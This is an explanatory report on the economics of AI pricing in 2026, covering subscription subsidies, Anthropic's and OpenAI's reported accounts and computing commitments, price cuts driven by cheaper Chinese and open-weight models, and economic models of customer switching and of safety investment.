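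Uber, a large AI customer, encouraged employees to use AI as much as possible and spent its whole 2026 AI budget within about four months (江瀚视野, 2026, *四个月烧光全年AI预算，为啥连Uber也烧不起token了？*). It then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. 江瀚视野 attributes the high spending to agents, AI programs that work through long tasks by themselves and use far more tokens than chatbots. By August, Uber had cut its AI costs even though usage was still rising (Mills, 2026, *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*).

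### Four meanings of "subsidy"

The simplest kind of subsidy is a price below the cost of inference. If an answer uses 3 cents of computing and sells for 2 cents, the company loses a cent on each one, and growth increases the loss, as it did for the ride company that charged $7. If the answer sells for 5 cents, it contributes 2 cents towards training and salaries, even if the company as a whole loses money.

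Paying customers can also support free ones. Suppose 90 people use a chatbot for free and cost the company 50 cents a month each, while ten subscribers pay $20 a month and cost $8 each. The company takes in $200, spends $45 + $80 = $125, and has $75 left. It does not need to raise prices later, because the subscribers already cover the free users. Advertising can help too. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). That is still only about a dollar a year for each of the more than one billion people who use ChatGPT each week.

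Under a flat monthly fee, light users subsidize heavy users, as they did at MoviePass. Suppose nine of the ten subscribers still cost $8 each, but the tenth runs agents all day and costs $150. The company spends $222 to earn $200. If it limits the tenth subscriber to $50 of computing, it spends $122 and makes $78, without changing the advertised price.

The research firm SemiAnalysis tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's subscriptions by running tasks on each plan and calculating what the tokens used would have cost a developer paying by the token. The highest result was about 70 times the subscription fee, according to *AI巨头的“Token补贴大战”，快打完了吗？* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 极客公园. At that ratio, a $200 plan would provide $14,000 worth of tokens. If serving those tokens cost the company 15% of their price, which was Anthropic's average across its business, it would spend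 $2,100 on that subscriber, still more than ten times the fee.

The ratio was highest on the most expensive plans. 极客公园 sees this as a deliberate way to attract developers, who may later bring in their whole teams. Some businesses were already benefiting from consumer prices. Axios reported that 28% of companies' spending on OpenAI's chat products in February 2026 went to personal plans.

Finally, revenue may cover inference but not training. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $3 billion over a year and costs $1 billion in inference. It has made a profit of $1 billion. But if the company spends $5 billion in the same year on training the next model, it reports a loss of $3 billion. The loss is an investment if the next model earns more than $5 billion after inference costs. If it only keeps existing customers from moving to a competitor, the $5 billion is closer to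 a running cost, which customers will eventually have to cover.

### Anthropic's accounts

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public. It added third-quarter results a week later. The table uses figures from Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) and Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile for investors.

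| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing, including training | $8.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.69 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating profit | $1.62 billion | $2.46 billion |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion |

The net losses have little to do with the price of AI. Anthropic had borrowed money through convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As the company's valuation rose, the shares lenders could receive became worth more, and accounting rules required Anthropic to record the increase as a loss, although it paid out no cash. These recorded increases made up $72.4 billion of the first-half loss.

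The adjusted profit has the opposite fault, because it leaves out some real costs. Anthropic excluded employees' pay in shares and its non-cash charitable contributions, which together came to $2.3 billion in the first half. Pay in shares is a cost to shareholders, since employees would presumably want more cash without it. Excluding the charitable contributions is easier to justify. A programme that matches employees' donations cost $2 billion in the third quarter, and without it Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

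Neither measure shows whether Anthropic sells its answers for less than they cost. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports the best figure for judging that, the $2.4 billion Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half. That is 15 cents for each dollar of revenue, which leaves the 85% margin in the title of *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo).

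The margin depends on how much of its computing Anthropic counts as serving customers. PitchBook (2026), an investment research company, had estimated a margin of about 44% for the second quarter before the prospectus came out. Even on the least favourable assumption, that all computing in the first half went to answering customers and none to training, Anthropic would have kept 45% of its revenue after paying for computing. Nearly half of its sales go through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those companies kept a fifth of that money, Anthropic's revenue would be about a tenth lower, still far above its whole computing bill.

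Anthropic therefore does not sell inference below cost on average, though it may do so on some subscriptions. Subscriptions brought in 21% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the rest came from customers who paid by usage.

Revenue also came close to covering all costs, including training. Kahn puts research and development spending at $9.7 billion in the first half and describes it as computing and infrastructure, but it is more than Anthropic's entire computing bill, so it presumably includes salaries and other costs. Adding the $2.4 billion spent on serving customers brings the total to $12.1 billion, well below the revenue of $16.3 billion. Sales, administration and other expenses slightly exceeded the remaining $4.2 billion, which left a small operating loss.

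Axios's claim about complex queries fits Anthropic's past better. Axios puts Anthropic's margin at −94% in 2024, meaning the company spent $1.94 for every dollar it took in, and at about 40% in 2025. Kahn's growth rates imply that serving customers cost Anthropic 88 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and 15 cents a year later. Some of the improvement may reflect a change in which models customers bought. But Anthropic's main competitors were all still in business and token prices were generally falling, so Anthropic stopped selling at a loss without the second step of predatory pricing, which is raising prices once competitors are gone.

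### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI had not published a prospectus by mid-November 2026, so its results come from what it told investors and from documents that the Wall Street Journal saw. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) summarises the results.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | about $10 billion |
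| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −150% | −109% |
| Spending per dollar of revenue | $2.50 | $2.09 |

The margin improved because revenue grew by a larger percentage than spending. But spending rose by about $4.1 billion and revenue by only $3.3 billion, so the loss still grew. It was almost as large as the $12 billion Uber lost from its operations in the five years from 2014 to 2018. In March, Axios had reported a forecast that OpenAI would burn through $14 billion in cash in all of 2026. OpenAI's adjusted losses for just two quarters came to $21 billion, although an operating loss can be larger or smaller than the cash a company uses.

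These figures exclude the items OpenAI removed when adjusting them, and combine the costs of training, free users and paying customers. OpenAI could be making money on every paid answer and spending it all on the next model, or losing money on both. The comparison with Anthropic is also inexact, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. No plausible correction for this difference would bring OpenAI close to breaking even.

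OpenAI thus looks more like pre-IPO Uber than Anthropic does. It has grown partly by cutting prices aggressively, and investors cover the shortfall. But many of its users pay nothing and may never pay, whereas even heavily subsidised Uber passengers usually paid something.

### Why computing differs from driving

Uber could reduce the cost of a ride by keeping its drivers busier, but a car that was never empty would still cost $30 an hour, as in the earlier example.

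Inference costs have no comparable floor, because better chips and software keep reducing the computing needed for an answer of a given quality. Suppose a company spends 10 cents to produce an answer and sells it for 8 cents, losing 2 cents. If the cost halves within a year, the company will make 3 cents per answer at the same price. Pricing below today's cost can therefore be a sensible bet that costs will fall, the kind of legitimate investment that Kaplow described.

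The saving does not all become profit, because many customers move to newer models and give them longer tasks. Anthropic charges $10 per million output tokens for its Sonnet 5.5 model and $50 for Fable 5.1, and an agent may call a model many times to complete one task. The company also has to keep training new models. Uber had to maintain its app, but it did not have to replace its core product every few months to keep customers.

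Growth can make computing more expensive for a while. In the third quarter Anthropic needed more capacity than it had reserved and spent $5 billion on short-term contracts, about half its computing bill. The company said such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its long-term contracts (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If it had bought the same capacity under long-term contracts for a third less, it would have saved about $1.7 billion and made an operating profit of $1.1 billion instead of a $567 million loss. Its revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to $1.72 in the third.

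### The risk in long contracts

Anthropic has promised to buy or lease very large amounts of computing capacity to avoid paying short-term prices. Published totals differ because they cover different contracts and dates. Most come from articles about the October prospectus, including *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Total | Reported by | What it covers |
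|---|---|---|
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing from the main suppliers |
| $630 billion | Tully | Seven contracts for cloud services and equipment |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing and leased chips |
| Roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz | An approximate total for all computing |
| $895.4 billion | EconoTimes | All purchases and leases in the November update, including deals signed after September |

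Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion, or about $441 billion. In the November total, $213.8 billion is for arrangements that Anthropic could still end or that depend on conditions not yet met. That leaves about $680 billion, or 76% of the total. Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts that do not set a fixed amount.

About half of the $895.4 billion falls due by the end of 2030, an average of roughly $105 billion a year. Payments due in the twelve months after September 2026 total $69.8 billion, slightly more than Anthropic would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its stock market listing in November raised $81.3 billion more, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq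 debut* (2026). Together these would cover about two years of average payments even with no revenue, which gives the company time to grow.

At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned, less than 2% of what it had committed to spend. Kahn notes that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

Suppose an AI company must pay $80 billion a year for computing and spends $20 billion on everything else. With revenue of $120 billion, it makes a profit of $20 billion. If competition cuts prices by 30% and customers use the same amount as before, revenue falls to $84 billion and the company loses $16 billion. Some of Anthropic's contracts require payment even for capacity it does not use, so a fall in demand would hurt it in much the same way. Uber paid its drivers mostly by the trip, so when passengers left, it no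 longer had to pay for their rides. In this respect Anthropic is more like a taxi owner with a loan on a medallion, who owed the same monthly payment however few passengers the cab carried.

Such contracts also make it harder to raise prices if the industry ends up with too much computing capacity. A company that has already paid for idle chips gains from selling their output at any price above the small cost of running them. If demand instead keeps growing, capacity under long contracts will replace the expensive short-term capacity, and Anthropic can earn more at the same prices.

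### What became more expensive in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans with OpenClaw, a popular tool for running AI agents. To keep using Claude with it, they had to pay for each token. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding product, said "our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", as Tangermann reports. For someone running agents all day on a flat fee, the change could mean a very large price increase.

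GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant owned by Microsoft, also moved to charging by the token around June, and developers protested. Anthropic's self-service plan for large organisations now starts at $20 a month for each employee, plus all use at the ordinary token rates. On this plan, Anthropic no longer risks losing money on heavy users.

Other prices went down. Google cut its cheapest AI subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June, according to *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (PYMNTS, 2026). *A Change in AI Strategy* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that OpenAI later cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80%. Anthropic's lower prices on new models and discounts for large customers reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

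Prices have therefore risen, as forecast, for people whose flat fee covered only a fraction of the computing they used. Unlike MoviePass, an AI company can restrict its heaviest users and still offer everyone else a useful service.

### Would competitors have to leave?

Anthropic would have had no operating loss in the third quarter if it had charged only 3.4% more and customers had bought just as much. A modest fall in the cost of computing would have had the same effect. Neither change would require a competitor to leave the market.

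OpenAI would have had to raise its prices by about 109% to break even on its adjusted figures, again assuming that nobody used less. This is far less realistic, since Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when one releases a better model. OpenAI has a better chance of breaking even if its revenue keeps growing and its training costs grow more slowly. Even then, it would have to earn a return on its past losses. At a required return of 10%, it would need an extra $2.1 billion in profit every year, indefinitely, on the $21 billion it lost in two quarters. Each further year of losses at that rate would add about $4 billion to that annual amount.

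极客公园 argues that China's DiDi could raise fares after its price war because drivers depended on its orders and passengers depended on its drivers, and it doubts that AI companies can do the same. This overstates how much people depended on any one ride-hailing app, since many drivers and riders used two. Uber and Lyft could still raise their fares because neither could afford to keep losing money. Prices can therefore rise without any competitor leaving the market, provided they all need higher prices.

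Google, by contrast, can pay for cheap AI out of its other businesses and makes its own chips, so OpenAI and Anthropic cannot expect to outlast it in a price war. Bill Maris, who founded Google's venture capital arm, asked on a podcast how they would respond if Google cut its token prices by 80%. If Anthropic matched the cut, answers that now sell for a dollar would bring in 20 cents and still cost about 15 cents to produce. The price would still cover inference, the cost an American court would compare it with in a predatory pricing case, but Anthropic would have only 5 cents left for training and everything else, down from 85.

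Axios expected prices to rise once AI companies had shareholders to satisfy, and Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Its shares opened 34% above the offering price, valuing the company at about $2 trillion. For investors to earn 10% a year on that without further growth, Anthropic would need to make $200 billion a year in profit, about twenty times its adjusted operating profit at the third-quarter rate. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at $80 billion a year by the end of October. Doubling every price without losing any customers would add only $80 billion a year, so most of the profit its shareholders are counting on has to come from people using far more AI.

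## Cheaper AI models: where the low prices come from and how the leaders responded

In the Uber comparison, the leading AI companies are the taxis, and Uber is a group of cheaper models, many of them Chinese and open-weight. These models are cheap partly because they need less computing, and partly because the leading companies charge far more than an answer costs to produce, which leaves rivals room to undercut them. OpenAI and Anthropic responded within weeks. Between July and November 2026, they cut the prices of their best models by 20%, and OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model by about 90%.

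### From $60 to 10 cents

AI companies usually charge one price for input, the text a customer sends to the model, and a higher one for output, the text the model writes. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) collects 62 prices from 2020 to 2026. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020, and Google charged $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, a 600-fold fall. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also much better than GPT-3, and on most tests it outperforms GPT-4, which cost $30 for the same amount of input in 2023.

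The 600-fold figure compares an expensive early model with one of the cheapest later ones. The median price fell less, from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, or roughly 60-fold. Du estimated that prices halved in 1.1 years for cheap models and about 1.5 years for mid-priced ones, but found no clear trend for the most expensive models. However, Du sorted models partly by price, counting those above $5 as flagships, so a model that became much cheaper dropped out of the flagship group. This made flagship prices look steadier than they were.

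Du dates a break in the price trend to 1 May 2024, using a statistical test of whether two trend lines fit the data better than one. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its V2 model at $0.14 per million input tokens, and OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5, a sixth of GPT-4's original price. GPT-4o-mini followed in July at $0.15. Du concludes that competition had replaced technical progress as the main reason prices were falling.

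The date is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 16 of the prices in the test came before the break. Du also tried many dates and kept the one with the strongest result, which makes a chance break look more significant than it is. Du's measure of technical progress also peaked in 2024, so we can't tell from the timing whether the break came from competition or better technology.

DeepSeek undercut OpenAI again in early 2025 with R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens, compared with $15 for OpenAI's o1. Du takes this 96% discount as proof that o1's price reflected market power, because nobody could profitably sell reasoning for $0.55 if it were inherently expensive to provide. But Du assumes, without showing it, that DeepSeek was making a profit at that price.

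### Prices at the end of 2026

The table gives prices per million tokens. Prices for the newest flagships come from *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Most of the others come from a data scientist's blog post, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). The price of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, comes from *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026).

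| Model | Weights | Input | Output | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | closed | $8 | $40 | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | closed | $8 | $40 | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | closed | $4 | $20 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | closed | $2 | $10 | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | closed | $0.10 | $0.50 | September 2026 |
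| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | open | – | $4.40 | August 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | open | $0.14 | $0.28 | April 2026 |

Open-weight models are no longer always the cheapest. Luna costs less than V4 Flash for input and more for output, so it is cheaper for jobs with at least six times as much input as output, such as summarising documents.

Agents complicate the comparison because they send the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Companies store the part the model has already processed, which is called caching, and charge much less for reading it again. Suppose a coding agent uses 10 million tokens of stored text, 300,000 tokens of new input and 100,000 tokens of output:

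| Model | Stored text | New input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $4.00 | $2.40 | $4.00 | $10.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $1.00 | $0.60 | $1.00 | $2.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.03 | $0.05 | $0.18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.03 | $0.04 | $0.03 | $0.10 |

The example assumes that every model needs the same number of tokens, which is rarely true. The same task would have cost $18 at the prices of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, so the new prices alone save 42%. But OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), so the new model must also have used fewer tokens. OpenAI says it beat Fable 5.2 on the same test at 5% of the cost, although the two have the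 same list prices. These are the seller's own comparisons, but they show that the price per token may be a poor guide to the price of a finished task.

### Why the cheap models are cheap

**Efficient designs.** DeepSeek's best-known saving comes from a design called mixture of experts, which divides much of the model into sections, the experts, and selects only a few of them to process each token. One DeepSeek model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the computing it would need if it used them all.

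Du attributes almost all of the fall in the cost of AI to software and design of this kind, and almost none to cheaper hardware. This estimate is what remains after subtracting the causes Du could measure. Du's separate measure of productivity compares a model's quality with its price, so a company that simply accepts a thinner margin appears to have become more efficient. The savings from better design are real, but their exact share is uncertain. These savings also explain the general fall in prices better than they explain why Chinese models are cheaper than American ones, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and anyone can adopt them.

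**Less spending on training.** Du puts the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $340 million and that of DeepSeek-V3 at $5.4 million, a 63-fold difference. DeepSeek spent less because OpenAI's model needed 115 times as many calculations. Du's figures imply that DeepSeek paid more per calculation, about $1.64 for every billion billion, compared with about $0.89 for OpenAI.

Du attributes the gap to mixture of experts. But even if GPT-4.5 did not use that design, an 18-fold saving would still leave a sixfold difference, probably because GPT-4.5 was a much larger project. DeepSeek's figure also covers only the final training run, not the research and failed experiments before it.

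Training costs matter to the price because companies have to recover them from sales. If each model processed 100 trillion tokens in its lifetime, OpenAI would have to earn $3.40 per million tokens to recover the cost of training GPT-4.5, and DeepSeek would have to earn about 5 cents for DeepSeek-V3. Across 18 models, Du found that a 1% higher training cost was associated with a 0.43% higher price. At that rate, a 63-fold difference in training cost would correspond to a sixfold difference in price. But models that cost more to train are usually also larger and more expensive to run, so the correlation does not show that training costs themselves raise prices.

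**Learning from the leaders.** A developer that follows can skip experiments that others have already run and published. It can also train its model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, and Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of gaining illicit access to Claude. Neither accusation shows how much of the Chinese models' ability came from copying. Distillation saves money only on training. The finished model needs as much computing per answer as any other model of the same design, so copying cannot explain low inference costs.

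**Thinner margins.** Liu reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $10 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Zhipu could charge this little without better technology or a subsidy if it accepted a thinner margin. Anthropic spent an average of 15 cents per dollar of revenue on serving its models in the first half of 2026. If that ratio held for Sonnet 5, a million output tokens cost about $1.50 to produce. A rival with the same costs could sell them for $4.40 and have $2.90 left for training and salaries.

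Even that may not cover those costs. Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, were making heavy losses when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. As with OpenAI, it is not clear from these losses whether the companies charge less for their answers than inference costs them.

**State support.** Chinese local governments have subsidised computing and electricity for AI companies. Du found no significant difference between what Chinese and American developers paid for computing, although decisive subsidies would be expected to make it much cheaper for the Chinese ones. Chinese companies paid an average of $2.41 per billion billion calculations in training, and American companies paid $2.25. However, outside estimates of training costs usually start from standard hardware prices, so they could miss a subsidy, and they do not cover the cost of inference. State support probably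 helps some companies survive their losses, but there is little evidence that it explains the low prices.

Some companies that offer cheap models earn money from other products. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that Alibaba publishes the weights of its Qwen models and also charges customers to run them on its cloud. A free model can pay for itself by bringing in cloud customers, much as Meituan's cheap bicycles brought people to an app where they also ordered meals.

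Meta, which earns its money from advertising, gave away its Llama models until 2025. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark, which people can use only through Meta's own apps and paid service. A company with other income can afford to give a model away for years, but it may later stop doing so.

### What open weights change

OpenAI sets the price of GPT-6.2 Astra wherever it is sold. Amazon and Microsoft charge the same price as OpenAI, or 10% more for versions tied to American data centres, according to ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

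The developer of an open-weight model has no such control, because other companies can host the model and sell access to it unless the licence forbids this. These hosts all offer the same model, so they compete mainly on price and speed. Their costs resemble a taxi's:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the server ÷ millions of tokens it processes per hour

Suppose a server costs $30 an hour and can process 30 million tokens an hour. A million tokens then cost $1 at full capacity and $2 at half capacity. If one host charges $3, another can take its customers by charging $2.50 and still make money, and a host with busy servers can charge even less. Competition should therefore push the price towards the cost of inference. The hosts did not pay to train the model, so their prices do not have to cover training, and the developer may earn nothing from their sales.

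This makes predatory pricing with an open-weight model very difficult. A developer could sell access below cost until its competitors gave up, but when it raised its price, other hosts would keep selling the same model, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Uber could end its discounts whenever it liked, and no one else could keep offering Uber rides at the old fare.

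The protection weakens over time, because customers will want newer models and a developer can keep those closed, as Meta did. The developer's older open model still limits what anyone can charge for work of that quality, but not what the developer can charge for a better model.

Very large open models also have fewer potential hosts. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes one byte of memory, the parameters alone fill 15 chips with 192 gigabytes each, while DeepSeek's model with 671 billion parameters fits on four. Mixture of experts does not reduce the memory needed, because the next token may need any of the experts, so all of them must be loaded. A host with thousands of customers can keep 15 chips busy, but a company that runs Kimi K3 only for its own staff may leave them idle for most of the day and could easily pay more per answer than it would for a closed model.

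### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

In mid-July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signalled price cuts to counter both Claude and the cheap Chinese models (Chang, 2026, *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war*). The table lists the main changes that followed, with prices per million tokens of input and output. Most of the dates come from Woolf.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 July | Anthropic launches Opus 5 at $5 and $25, half the price of Fable 5 |
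| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, from $1 and $6 to $0.20 and $1.20 |
| 10 August | Anthropic cancels a planned price rise for Sonnet 5, which stays at $2 and $10 |
| 21 August | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 and $30 to $4 and $20 for three months |
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 and cuts the price of stored text from $1 to $0.25 |
| 22 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10 and GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. Anthropic launches Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20 |
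| 9 November | Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 |
| 17 November | OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 |

New York's taxi owners could do none of this because the city set their fares, so the comparison between AI companies and taxis fails in this respect.

OpenAI attributed its price cuts to efficiency. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the company's own model rewrote some of the software that runs it, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Experiments that the model designed and ran also made it over 15% more efficient at generating tokens. If these savings are separate, together they would cut computing costs by about 30% (0.80 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.70). Luna's price fell by 80%, so the rest of the cut must have come from other improvements or from OpenAI's margin.

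Competition very likely determined how much of the saving OpenAI passed on. Woolf notes that on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost, Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) says that price cuts often come months after a launch, but this one came after three weeks. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes cheaper American models as an attempt to keep customers who were moving to Chinese ones.

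OpenAI and Anthropic were also competing with each other. Two days after Fable 5.1 appeared, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the same input and output prices, and on 22 September the two companies released cheaper models within hours of each other. Some of these cuts would probably have come without any Chinese competition. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, said the price war was reducing both companies' ability to profit from AI (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*).

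Luna, which competes directly with cheap open-weight models, became 90% cheaper for input and 92% cheaper for output between June and September. Fable and Astra became only 20% cheaper. American Airlines fought People Express in a similar way, with deep discounts for holidaymakers and full fares for business travellers. An AI company can separate its customers without advance-purchase rules, because those who need the best model will pay for it and the rest will choose the cheap one. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes OpenAI's range this way, with Luna and Sol for common business tasks and Astra for the hardest ones.

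A cheap model has to be good enough for this to work. Woolf considered GPT-6 Sol a disappointment, and OpenAI replaced it after a week with GPT-6.1 Sol at the same input and output prices. A company's cheap model can also take sales from its expensive one, the risk that made disk drive companies hesitate. Woolf judged Opus 5.5 better than Fable 5.1, which had come out three weeks earlier at two and a half times the price. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 anyway, presumably because customers could otherwise have bought something similar from OpenAI.

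After cutting its prices by 80%, a company has to sell five times as many tokens to bring in the same revenue. Growth of this kind is possible. Vercel, which connects software developers to many different models, found that its customers paid 57% less per token in October 2026 than in April but spent more in total, so they must have used more than 2.3 times as many tokens. Part of the fall in the average price may come from customers choosing cheaper models rather than from price cuts.

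### Using price and openness to keep a customer

A company can also use a low price to make customers less likely to leave. Xu and colleagues modeled this mathematically with three companies. An established AI developer (the incumbent) sets its fee and decides how open to be. A customer, such as the maker of a coding tool, adapts the developer's AI model for its own users. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing AI model, and the customer decides whether to switch.

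Openness here means everything that makes a model easier to adapt, from good documentation to downloadable weights. It encourages customers to use the incumbent's model more, and they learn how to get the best from it as they do. But some of what the incumbent publishes also makes the entrant's model easier to adapt.

Suppose that adapting any new model costs the customer $100,000, and that both developers will charge the same fee in the second period. The customer's experience with the incumbent saves it $40,000 if it stays, and the incumbent's published material saves it $50,000 if it switches. Staying costs $60,000 and switching costs $50,000, so the customer leaves. The incumbent can keep the customer in two ways:

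- If it publishes less, so that the material saves only $30,000, switching costs $70,000 and the customer stays.
- If it lowers its first fee, so that the customer uses the model more and its experience saves $60,000, staying costs $40,000 and the customer stays despite the published material.

Which strategy pays best depends on how much the customer's experience is worth. Xu and colleagues identify three:

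| Value of experience with one model | Fee | Openness | Customer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ("Harvest") | High | Full | Switches to the entrant |
| Medium ("Defend") | High | Restricted | Stays |
| High ("Dominate") | Low | Greater, but still partial | Stays |

Their main analysis assumes that the entrant will arrive whatever the incumbent does, so it explains how an incumbent might keep a customer from choosing the entrant. It does not show that low prices stop anyone from entering.

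Xu and colleagues find that a law requiring developers to be fully open can do more harm than good, an effect they call the openness trap. Under "Dominate", the incumbent keeps its first fee low because it expects to keep the customer. If the law makes switching so attractive that the customer will leave anyway, the incumbent loses its reason to keep that fee low and raises it. The customer then adapts and uses the model less in the first period, and this loss can outweigh the later benefit of an easier switch. The trap can disappear if the customer's experience is also useful with other models.

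"Dominate" is the strategy closest to Uber's, since the developer accepts less money now to have a customer later. It is doubtful that this strategy describes the price cuts of 2026. Woolf finds that changing models in a coding tool often takes only a toggle, which suggests that experience with one model is worth little. If so, the theory predicts high fees and full openness, but OpenAI and Anthropic lowered their fees and kept their best models closed. The prediction probably fails because the theory assumes the incumbent has no competitor in the first period, while OpenAI and Anthropic already had several.

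### Does open-weight competition reduce spending on safety?

Lower prices leave AI companies with less money, and one might expect them to save on making their models safe. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different conclusion, though for a narrow kind of safety. In Tsoy's mathematical model, one AI provider serves several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency pays for it in fines or lost reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such accidents with extra training:

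cost per sale = a + b ÷ (amount of safety training)^β

The parameter a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is the size of the avoidable accident costs, and β determines how quickly those costs fall as training increases. The provider chooses its safety training first and then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies decide whether to add their own training, then compete for customers.

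The provider tends to spend too little because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose the provider and an agency split the gains from their deal equally. Safety training that costs the provider $2 million and saves the agency $3 million is worthwhile overall, but the provider won't pay for it because it can raise its fee by only $1.5 million. It would pay for the training if the cost were $1 million.

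An open-weight model gives the agency a fallback if the bargaining fails. Suppose the provider's model is worth $10 million to the agency before the extra training, and a free open one is worth $6 million. Without the open model, the two split $10 million and the provider gets $5 million. With it, they split only the $4 million difference and the provider gets $2 million. But the $1 million training raises the provider's fee by $1.5 million in either case, so it remains worthwhile. Tsoy therefore finds that open-weight competition lowers the provider's fees and leaves its spending on safety unchanged.

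An agency that switches to the open model generally ends up with less safety training in total, because it loses the safety training the provider would have done. The total is the same only if the agency would have added to the provider's training anyway to reach the level it wanted.

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its competitors, so each agency invests more in safety than would maximize the industry's combined profit. But strong competition also shrinks the agencies' profits, which reduces the benefit of investing, so total investment in safety can fall.

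These results depend on the strong assumptions that all the agencies are alike and that AI saves them too little for any of them to drive the others out of business. The open-weight result comes from a short extension of the main analysis, which treats the open model as equal to the provider's apart from the extra training. That result also holds only if the provider can stay in business on its lower fees. If the provider in the example had other costs of $3 million, it could pay them out of $5.5 million but not out of $2.5 million.

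Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only accidents that cost the customer money. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives better advice, but it has little reason to pay for research into whether a future model could escape human control. An AI company has to fund that research from the money left after its other costs, and a price war leaves less of it.

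## Which AI customers switch: quality, switching costs and government restrictions

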